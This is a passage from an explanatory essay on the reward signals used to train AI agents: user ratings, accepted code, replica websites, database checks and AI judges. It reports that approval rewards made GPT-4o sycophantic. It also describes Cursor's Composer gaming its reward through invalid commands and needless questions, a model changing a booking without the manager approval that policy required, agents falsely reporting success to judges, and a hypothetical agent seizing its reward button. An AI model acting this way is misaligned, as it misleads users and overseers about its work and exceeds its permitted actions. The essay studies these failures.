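In the comments below his post, Byrnes describes a simple arrangement that would satisfy these assumptions for a time. An agent's owner holds a reward button and presses it only when sure that the work succeeded, for instance after the money has arrived in the bank and a waiting period has passed. Byrnes thinks this would produce profitable agents until one became able to seize the button. A commenter doubted that agents would get that far, because if they keep producing work that only looks good, developers will have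 to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable ones. Much of the disagreement is about how often people can tell good work from bad after seeing the result. People can usually tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry, but Byrnes thinks they cannot reliably judge AI alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years.

### When the reward is the user's approval

User approval can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in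 check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

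This partly supports Silver and Sutton, because people objected and OpenAI reversed the change within days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the feedback that should have exposed the fault had been favourable. OpenAI published no measurement of the sycophancy and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

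Meta ran a cleaner experiment on the same kind of signal. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

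| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model learned this correlation, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. A milder version, with less weight on hearts, increased the number it received with only small drawbacks, which suggests that approval can be useful as a minor part of a reward. But Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone.

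Users usually give a thumbs-up or a heart just after reading the reply, before they have acted on any advice in it. Although "likes" are on the essay's list of grounded rewards, these ratings are therefore closer to an expert's judgment of a recipe than to a report from someone who has eaten the cake. This also makes user satisfaction an unreliable top-level goal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

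A user's next message carries more information than a button press, but it is harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare, and some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request. GPT-4o-mini was right 55% of the time when asked to label each message as positive, negative or no feedback. Training on the content of complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

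*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses such a complaint without turning it into a score. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and writes "I said YES or NO only". The same model then rereads its answer with the complaint in view. If it gave token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ without the complaint and gives it $h_i$ in hindsight, the advantage of that token is

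$$A_i = \log \frac{h_i}{p_i}$$

If the complaint lowers the probability of the opening word from 0.4 to 0.02, that word has an advantage of −3.0, and training makes it less likely. The method depends on the model understanding the complaint and on the complaint being fair.

### Learning from the code that programmers keep

Programmers give a better signal than chat users because they have to live with the code they accept. The code editor Cursor has a feature, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

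$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%, so the model learns when to stay silent without a separate filter. The policy gradient needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and updates it again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they did not want.

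Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, with automatic tests before each release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are modest gains from billions of tokens of interaction, and the team describes the objective as noisy.

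Composer also learned two ways around its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor then counted those examples as failures. Later the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward.

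Jackson, Trapani and colleagues treat each such hack as a bug report, and argue that real users, unlike a benchmark, will object to an agent that cheats. Both repairs are examples of the correction that Silver and Sutton describe. They are also examples of the debugging loop that Byrnes expects to work for now, because the agent did not hide the hacks and Cursor could see them in its records.

Programmers fix suggested code as well as accepting or rejecting it. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used those fixes to train the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, which more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day. When the model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever now fills the gap between the two recorded pieces as the right answer.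 A larger language model trims this text to what the programmer needed at the time of the request, and a model-based check removes faulty or unsafe samples. About one sample in 11 is empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

Dong and colleagues used 50,000 of these samples to train a model of about 7 billion parameters to reproduce the final code. Over five months, as they refined the process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all code written rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers. The internal figures compare successive months rather than two groups of users at the same time, so other changes in that period may have contributed.

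Echo's training step is imitation learning, with the programmer's final code as the demonstration, although Dong and colleagues present it as learning from experience. This limits what the model can learn, because it gets no credit for a fix better than the programmer's. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick workaround, and that in projects lasting weeks it is hard to tell which suggestion led to the result.

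### How the signals compare

| Signal | Delay | Noise | Cost to the developer | Ways to improve it without better work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating before use | Minutes to days | Misses effects that the expert did not foresee | High, because experts need pay | Persuasive writing |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Seconds | High, and few users respond | Very low | Flattery, cheerful goodbyes |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Seconds | Moderate, since accepted code may still have bugs | Low | Suggesting only easy code |
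| Edits kept and follow-up messages | Up to an hour or so | High, so training needs large batches | Low | Asking questions instead of editing |
| Final code after the user's changes | Minutes to hours | Moderate, with unrelated additions and workarounds | Moderate, because other models have to clean the data | Flawed suggestions that users leave in place |
| Exam result | Months | Low for what the exam covers | Low if the user takes the exam anyway | Past papers, cheating |

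The fastest signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but an agent can often improve them through style alone. Waiting until the user has tried the result makes deception harder, but it yields fewer data points and makes it less clear which action led to the result. Programming allows an unusually good compromise, since a programmer often discovers within minutes that a suggestion does not work. A patient who follows a health agent's advice may wait months for a result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

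The low costs in the table apply only to companies that already have many users. Tab can learn from hundreds of millions of requests a day because programmers use it for their own work. A developer training a new agent to shop or book travel doesn't have that many users, and cannot let the agent place thousands of real orders to learn from customers' complaints.

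## Why websites do not tell an agent whether it succeeded, and what test copies of them provide

A developer without users might instead let a booking agent practise on travel websites and compute a reward from what happens there. But the developer can rarely compute that reward, because the websites are built for human customers, who can notice a mistake later and phone to correct it.

### A booking with the wrong date

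Suppose a user in London asks the agent to book a guesthouse for two nights from 4 March 2027. The agent fills in the booking form, typing 04/03/2027 as the arrival date, and clicks "Send". The guesthouse's software treats the first number as the month, so it stores the date as 3 April. The next page reads "Thank you, your request has been submitted" and shows no date.

| | If the software reads the day first | If the software reads the month first |
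|---|---|---|
| What the agent typed | 04/03/2027 | 04/03/2027 |
| What the agent sees | "Thank you, your request has been submitted" | "Thank you, your request has been submitted" |
| Arrival date in the site's database | 4 March | 3 April |
| Correct reward | 1 | 0 |

The database is part of the state $s$, while the page is only the observation $O(s)$. If $s$ contains the right date and $s'$ the wrong one, then

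$$O(s) = O(s') \quad \text{but} \quad r(s) = 1, \; r(s') = 0$$

A function that receives only the page must return the same number in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A more sophisticated function would have the same problem, even if its input also included everything the agent typed.

The error then affects training. Suppose the agent makes four attempts on this site. In the first two, it picks the date from a calendar and the site stores it correctly. In the third, it types 04/03/2027, and in the fourth, it gives up before sending the form. A reward for reaching the thank-you page gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.58 for each submission and −1.73 for the attempt that gave up, so it reinforces the wrong date as strongly as the right one. A reward computed from the database would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

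Zhang and colleagues' paper on early experience describes reinforcement learning as hard to apply to websites because, for example, a site may accept a form without confirming that the entries are correct. The paper gives this difficulty as a reason most language agents still learn from demonstrations.

Sometimes the agent can check the date elsewhere, because many sites list a customer's bookings on another page or send a confirmation by email. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a screen, argues that an interface often provides more objective evidence than free text does, such as a new web address, a changed page element or a confirmed database transaction. But this evidence helps only if it bears on whatever went wrong. In the booking example, the web address changes and the thank-you page appears as expected, even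 though the booking starts a month after the guest will arrive.

### What a verifiable reward requires

Live websites do not adequately provide any of the four things a developer needs to compute a reliable reward for the booking: access to the final state, an agreed right answer, a way to reset the site, and a check that does no harm.

The final state is stored on the guesthouse's server, and the developer would need permission from the owner of every site the agent practised on.

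The request "two nights from 4 March" has an agreed right answer, but "somewhere nice near the station" does not. Even for a precise request, the right answer can change overnight, since the cheapest flight on Monday may be gone by Tuesday.

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the website must be reset before each attempt. If the first of 16 attempts books the last room, the other 15 face a different, impossible task. The developer cannot restore the guesthouse's database to its state before the booking.

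Training on real websites can cause harm, because every successful attempt books a real room and may charge a real card. Phoning the owner to confirm the date would be a good way to check one booking, but the owner would not put up with 16 calls for each training task.

Live sites also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A cookie notice or newsletter pop-up may cover a button on one attempt and not the next. Hu and colleagues mention redesigns and A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a page. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that timeouts and bot detection make training on live sites unstable. If a site blocks the agent as a suspected bot, a simple success check records a failure, and training then discourages actions that may have been correct.

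An agent also has little to learn from during a task. Hu and colleagues say typical screen tasks take 50 to 200 steps, with a reward of 0 at every step until the task is complete. A booking form may display "step 3 of 4", but the counter advances whenever the software accepts the entries, even if they are wrong. Rewarding the agent for advancing the counter would therefore train it to press "Next". An error message such as "Please enter a valid date" is more informative, and a later section describes how agents can learn from page changes like this without any reward.

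### Whether the agent can practise

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks this discussion focuses too much on verification. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he asks why computer use has improved more slowly than coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to verify whether, say, an Etsy order went through. He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time.

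Coding meets this condition. A thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a software project and try to add the same missing feature. If a thousand agents tried the same checkout on Amazon, the company would detect and block them.

Patel bases his argument on how inefficiently models learn. A person can usually work out an unfamiliar booking site in one visit, while a model in training needs many attempts, so he expects slow progress wherever attempts are expensive or impossible to repeat. He says progress may also be slow because models get less good visual material than text in their first stage of training, and because an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's input as a million tokens of text.

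Recent scores loosely fit the argument. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as copying results from a spreadsheet into a report, The AGI Company reports a score of 76.26% for its agent, compared with about 72% for people. OSWorld runs on virtual machines, which developers can copy and restore. On live websites, the best agent in a comparison that Kar and colleagues published in May 2026 completed 64.7% of the tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. Patel would predict the lower score on live websites, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks and grading, so the gap could have other causes.

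A third benchmark complicates his explanation, because it involves no screens, pop-ups or bot blocking. In ThinkingBox-Bench, agents handle customer service and office support by calling software tools directly, and each attempt starts from identical records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and passed all 20 attempts on 47.53% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in August, so the best score is probably higher now. Still, a leading model failed about a third of its attempts at work that is both verifiable and repeatable. Perhaps the work is hard, or the model had never practised anything like it.

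Unlike test scores, training experiments can at least partly distinguish between these explanations, because they take one model and add practice. The agent needs somewhere to practise, and Patel proposes cloning common websites and applications. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had already described a supply chain of companies that build such environments to teach models to use a browser or Excel. He thinks building clones is currently too laborious to scale, but expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate ones, and says computer use "may soon be solved".

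### Websites that a developer can reset

Shuyan Zhou, Frank Xu and collaborators released WebArena, an early set of copies, in July 2023. According to AI Engineer's guide to training environments, researchers run these websites themselves, can reset them, and grade attempts by outcome. The sites include a shop, a forum and a content management system. If the guesthouse's site were among them, a short program could look up the arrival date after each attempt, compare it with 4 March, and then restore the database.

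A collection of test copies meets all four requirements, but people have to build every site by hand. Kar and colleagues at Apple object that such collections cover only a few kinds of website. An agent trained on one shop may learn where that shop puts its buttons rather than how to use shops in general.

Weblica, a system built by Kar and colleagues, makes copies of websites in bulk in two ways. The first is to record a visit to a real site, including everything the server sent, and play it back to the agent. Requests contain details that change on every visit, such as timestamps and session codes, so an automated process writes rules for each site that ignore these details when matching a new request to a recorded one. Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 recorded environments in which the task could still be completed. A recording preserves the look and layout of the real page but contains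 only the replies the server gave on that visit. It therefore works well for looking up opening hours but badly for making a booking, because the server has to store something new.

For tasks like that, Kar and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write new websites. Each request combined a skill to practise, such as choosing a date, with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles, because without this variety the sites looked alike. This produced 2,560 training sites with 44,227 tasks. An action on a locally hosted site takes 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, which made training 30% to 40% faster overall.

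The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on generated and live sites alike:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sites not used in training | 56.9% | 70.6% | 13.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| DeepShop (live) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| WebTailBench (live) | 21.8% | 33.5% | 11.7 |

The trained model scored 70.6% on generated sites and 39.2% on live ones. The original model had a similar gap, so the live tasks are probably just harder. The gains from training are a better measure of whether the skills transferred, and they were nearly as large on live sites. Not all of the gains came from practice, because the model first learned to imitate 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model.

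Weblica makes tasks repeatable but does not make the reward verifiable. The generated sites have no server or database and store entries such as a shopping basket in the browser. GPT-4o decides whether the agent succeeded from the screenshots and the list of actions, and it agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Like any reward computed from the page, its judgment can miss a wrong date if the confirmation page omits the date.

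### Grading the database

Microsoft's ThinkingBox keeps the database and leaves out the web page, because an agent can say it has finished a task when the database shows it hasn't (Kundu, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, 2026). In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet room, and the agent replies that it has added the request. The field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

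Each task in ThinkingBox begins with a known set of records and an open request. A second language model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks for them. The agent can change the records only through the tools provided. When the conversation ends, a program computes a hash of the database (a short code that changes if any record changes) and compares it with the hash of the expected result. The agent may take any route to that result, but it fails the task if it misses a change or makes an extra one. Every attempt gets its own fresh copy of the records.

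Kundu and Milletari then used this check as a training reward. In *ThinkingBox: Catching failures and training agents* (2026), they describe a traveller who wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and the payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

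PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, gives the results on all 507 benchmark tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed on at least one attempt | 453 | 446 |

This is good evidence for Patel's view that repeatable practice helps, but the last row shows a limit. The model became much more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time, but the number it could do at all fell slightly. This is a likely result of the training method, since the team used GRPO on 187 tasks it had chosen because the original model passed them only some of the time.

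It is less clear how far the improvement extends to new kinds of work. The team's blog post said the benchmark covered different domains from the training tasks, but the notes published with the code described the test tasks as new ones from the same domains and expressly made no claim beyond that. The 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot settle the question. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports a comparable gain in a simulated support desk at a PC parts company, where training raised success on unseen tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. Experts wrote the grading criteria for that environment.

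A database check covers only what the database records. An agent that adds the quiet-room request should also tell the traveller that the hotel cannot guarantee it, but no field stores that warning. ThinkingBox therefore uses a judge model to answer one narrow question about the reply. The database check would also miss an agent looking up another customer's address along the way, because the lookup does not change the final records. An exact comparison can also be too strict. It might reject a request for a room "far from the lift" although any receptionist would understand it.

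Pass-or-fail grading also works poorly on hard tasks, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and environments, found that only 16.8% of its tasks produced any reward in four attempts by one model. When it rewarded the fraction of criteria that an attempt met, the figure rose to 82.7%. Partial credit lets the agent learn from attempts that partly succeed, but it can overvalue a useless result. For example, the guesthouse booking would earn 0.8 if it had five fields and only the date was wrong.

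ThinkingBox also separates the agent's failures from equipment failures. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, it reports a crashed tool or a lost connection separately and never counts either as a failed task. On a live website, the developer would often be unable to tell a lost connection from a mistake by the agent. ThinkingBox also keeps the grading code and the customer's private details out of the agent's reach, so the agent cannot read the answer.

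### Environments that a language model imagines

Even a generated website takes effort to build. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, which replaces the website with a language model. When the agent acts, the model reasons about what would happen next and writes the resulting state, based on the task, the action and the history so far. It also draws on a store of earlier interactions to keep its predictions realistic. The same model generates new tasks and adjusts their difficulty so that they remain challenging as the agent improves.

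The DreamGym paper reports consistent gains for agents trained entirely in imagined environments and for agents that went on to real ones. Imagined environments are cheaper because nobody has to write, host or reset a site, but nothing forces the imagined site to behave like a real one. In the booking example, a simulator given "4 March" in the task might well treat 04/03/2027 as 4 March and report a successful booking. The agent would then be rewarded for practising the mistake. A coded copy of the site can contain errors too, but a developer can find them by reading the code, and they stay the same from one attempt to the next.

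### What a copy leaves out

A test copy of a website contains only what its builders thought to include. A copy of a hotel site will have the calendar and the payment page, but it may not simulate another guest booking the room while the agent is typing, or a discount expiring at midnight. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* similarly argues that an environment for training reliable web agents has to reproduce every layer, from the buttons down to the behaviour of the underlying system.

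Rich Sutton doubts that this can ever be enough. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he called the idea that synthetic data could take models beyond the human internet "a big mistake". He said the world is so complex that "any simulation of it is microscopic". His co-founder Khurram Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, so their expertise limits how far the method can go.

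One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulators and to correct them each time the cars met something unexpected. He doesn't object to simulators themselves, but wants each agent to learn its own from a lifetime of experience, like the world models in Silver and Sutton's essay. DreamGym's simulator is also a learned model, but the agent does not build it this way.

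Sutton's examples of what no simulation can capture are the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts in another person's mind. A website is easier to simulate because it is itself a program, and a good enough copy could behave identically. But an agent cannot learn from a copy of a booking form that the guesthouse's owner ignores requests that arrive on a Sunday. The results from Weblica and ThinkingBox are a fair answer to Sutton for tasks that end when the software has stored the right record, but not for tasks that depend on what people do next.

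Patel makes much the same distinction. Starting a business or winning a court case takes months or years, and nobody can rerun the case with one argument changed to see whether that argument persuaded the judge.

### Checks that can only prove failure

Nearly all the reliable evidence a live website gives an agent is evidence of failure. If the last page displays "No rooms available", the agent has not booked a room, but "Thank you" can appear whether the booking is right or wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this kind of check one-sided because an attempt it rejects is almost certainly wrong, but many of the attempts it accepts are wrong too.

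In programming, logic and mathematics, an answer that fails a check for errors is usually wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. Programming contests publish a few example tests for each problem and keep the rest secret. A program that fails a published test must be wrong. Of the programs by one small model, Qwen3-4B, that passed the published tests, 20.7% were still wrong on one set of problems and 64.5% on another. For mathematics, the model searched its own solutions for errors. Of the solutions it rejected, 95.8% were wrong, but it caught only 12.5% of all the wrong ones.

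Ordinary GRPO would reward everything that the check accepts, including the wrong solutions that slip through. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) gives no attempt a positive reward and only makes rejected attempts less likely. For a group of $G$ attempts of which the check accepts $c$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i \,\text{rejected}} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

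Here $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability of the rejected attempt $y_i$ under the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ is its probability under a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty fades. Training lowers the loss by making the rejected attempts less probable.

The fraction inside the logarithm weakens the downward push on an attempt as the current model's probability for it falls below the reference copy's. With $\beta = 1$, the push has a strength of 1 while the two models agree, and 0.18 once the current model assigns the attempt a tenth of the probability that the reference copy does. The loss is also multiplied by $c/G$, the share of attempts the check accepts, because pushing a model away from a wrong answer does not teach it a better one. If the check accepts 4 attempts out of 16, the model evidently has some better options, and the loss counts at a quarter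 of full weight. If the check rejects all 16, the weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on the programming set where 20.7% of accepted programs were wrong. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
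| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

With a single attempt, GRPO did far better than NOPO, despite its flawed rewards. With many attempts, NOPO did better, and GRPO eventually fell below the untrained model. GRPO had made the model concentrate on solutions it was already likely to produce, much as ThinkingBox training made the agent more consistent but left it able to solve slightly fewer tasks. NOPO preserved more variety, which helps when something, such as the full set of secret tests, can pick out the one good attempt among hundreds. It is less useful for a task like booking a room, where the user wants the first attempt to be right.

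Xu and colleagues did not test the method on websites, where its usefulness would depend on how many failures leave a visible trace. ThinkingBox provides some evidence that many do. Across the 12 models that Microsoft examined, an average of 77.5% of failed attempts involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent never recovered. Completed but incorrect changes, like the booking for 3 April, made up 12.1%. A one-sided check could catch many failures of the more common kind if it could tell when an agent had recovered from an error. But it would accept the April booking every time, so NOPO would neither reward nor discourage the wrong date.

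## AI models as judges of success

A developer who cannot inspect a website's database can still ask another AI model whether an attempt succeeded. Weblica did this, and its judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time. A database check needs a program for each kind of task, while one judge model can grade a flight search and a shoe order from the same instructions. Hu and colleagues describe a tension between reliability and scale in reward design. The loss of reliability depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes as well as the number.

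### What the judge reads and returns

OpenWebRL, a June 2026 system for training agents on live websites, uses a fairly typical judge. For each completed attempt, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, gave GPT-4.1 the task instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots, and a list of the agent's actions with a short note on what each one changed in the browser. The judge returns either SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS, and a short program converts this verdict to $J = 1$ or $J = 0$. The program looks for NOT SUCCESS first, because a search for SUCCESS alone would find it in every verdict. The reward is then

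$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if repeated format errors ended the attempt} \\ 0 & \text{if the agent ran out of steps, gave no answer or broke the format} \\ J & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the judge fails to respond in time, the developer can drop the attempt from training instead of counting it as a failure.

An AI judge replaces the checking program but does not supply missing evidence, so it would probably accept the guesthouse booking for the wrong date.

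### What a judge with 90% accuracy rewards

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 20 of them succeed. A judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Failures | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The judge is right on 90 of 100 attempts, but 8 of the 26 attempts it rewards, or 31%, are failures. Its precision, the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded, is therefore 69%. Its recall, the share of successful attempts that it rewards, is 90%.

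Precision also depends on the agent. If a share $p$ of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and $b$ of failures, the share of rewards that go to failures is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With the same judge, 7% of the attempts marked as successes are actually failures if the agent succeeds 60% of the time, but 68% are if it succeeds 5% of the time. The judge is therefore least useful on the hardest tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

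Errors unrelated to what the agent did are fairly harmless. If $r$ is the true result, 1 or 0, the judge's average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid r] = b + (a-b)\,r = 0.1 + 0.8\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant 0.1. Successes still score higher than failures, by 0.8 on average instead of 1. In a large group where 20% of attempts succeed, the average advantage of a success falls from 2.0 to 1.46, and a failure's rises from −0.5 to −0.36. Training is slower but still moves in the same direction, and more attempts average out the noise.

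The noise is greater on tasks that the agent cannot do at all. With a perfect check, a group of 16 failures produces no update. A judge that accepts one failure in ten will accept at least one of the 16 in 81% of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, and the update then moves the model a long way towards whatever the attempt contained.

Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose the task is to buy a box of cereal, and in all eight accepted failures the agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped. If the judge always accepts this but accepts real purchases only 90% of the time, stopping at the basket earns an average reward of 1 and buying earns 0.9. The table above doesn't change, but training now favours stopping, and extra attempts only teach the mistake more reliably. Eventually the agent might stop at the basket every time and the judge would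 accept every attempt.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts can therefore overstate its accuracy during training. At the start of training, 8% of attempts stop at the basket, and the judge wrongly counts them as successes. Once half of attempts stop there, the judge is wrong at least half the time.

### How accurate judges are

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the basket and reported what it had found, but didn't buy it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

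Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, using tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled each trajectory. A second expert checked some of them and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, very close to that of the invented judge above.

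Many of the judges' errors came from trusting the agent's own account. In one task, the agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID number and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row but stated that the item was in the second row, and a judge without screenshots accepted the claim. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to report success even when it had failed.

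The benchmarks' own rules, by contrast, were too strict. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of real successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer. The GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena was 42.3% according to experts, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the rules. Rules are therefore unreliable for judging free-text answers, though less so for checking a database record.

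*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which is designed to depend less on the agent's account. A model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and discards those with low scores. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contained false statements, which led an older judge to accept failures.

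With the reasoning model o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the older judge. A version that used a small trained model to choose the screenshots reached 87.0%. Selecting screenshots matters most in long attempts, because a judge that sees only the last page misses earlier mistakes, and 100 pages at once can exceed its input limit. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later used WebJudge to grade desktop tasks and measured 90% agreement with people.

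These gains in precision usually came at the expense of recall, as scores on AgentRewardBench show:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with a text description of the page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| WebJudge with the small trained model | 75.7% | 58.0% |
| OpenWebRL's own 8B judge | 72.8% | 72.5% |

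WebJudge with o4-mini reached a precision of 82.0%, but it too rejected many real successes.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the use. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that accepting a failure is worse than rejecting a success, because it lets a broken agent through, while rejecting a success only requires a retry. They had a model rewrite its judging instructions after comparing its verdicts with the true outcomes of customer-service tasks. The share of failed attempts that the judge accepted fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The argument about the two errors is sound, but showing that the method works would require a much larger test.

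### What a judge's errors cost in training

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested language models as judges and then trained agents on the judges' verdicts. For the test, they had people label 931 attempts at tasks in 68 Android apps. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across six judging methods and five language models. A simple method that showed the model the actions and up to 48 screenshots did about as well as the elaborate ones, or better.

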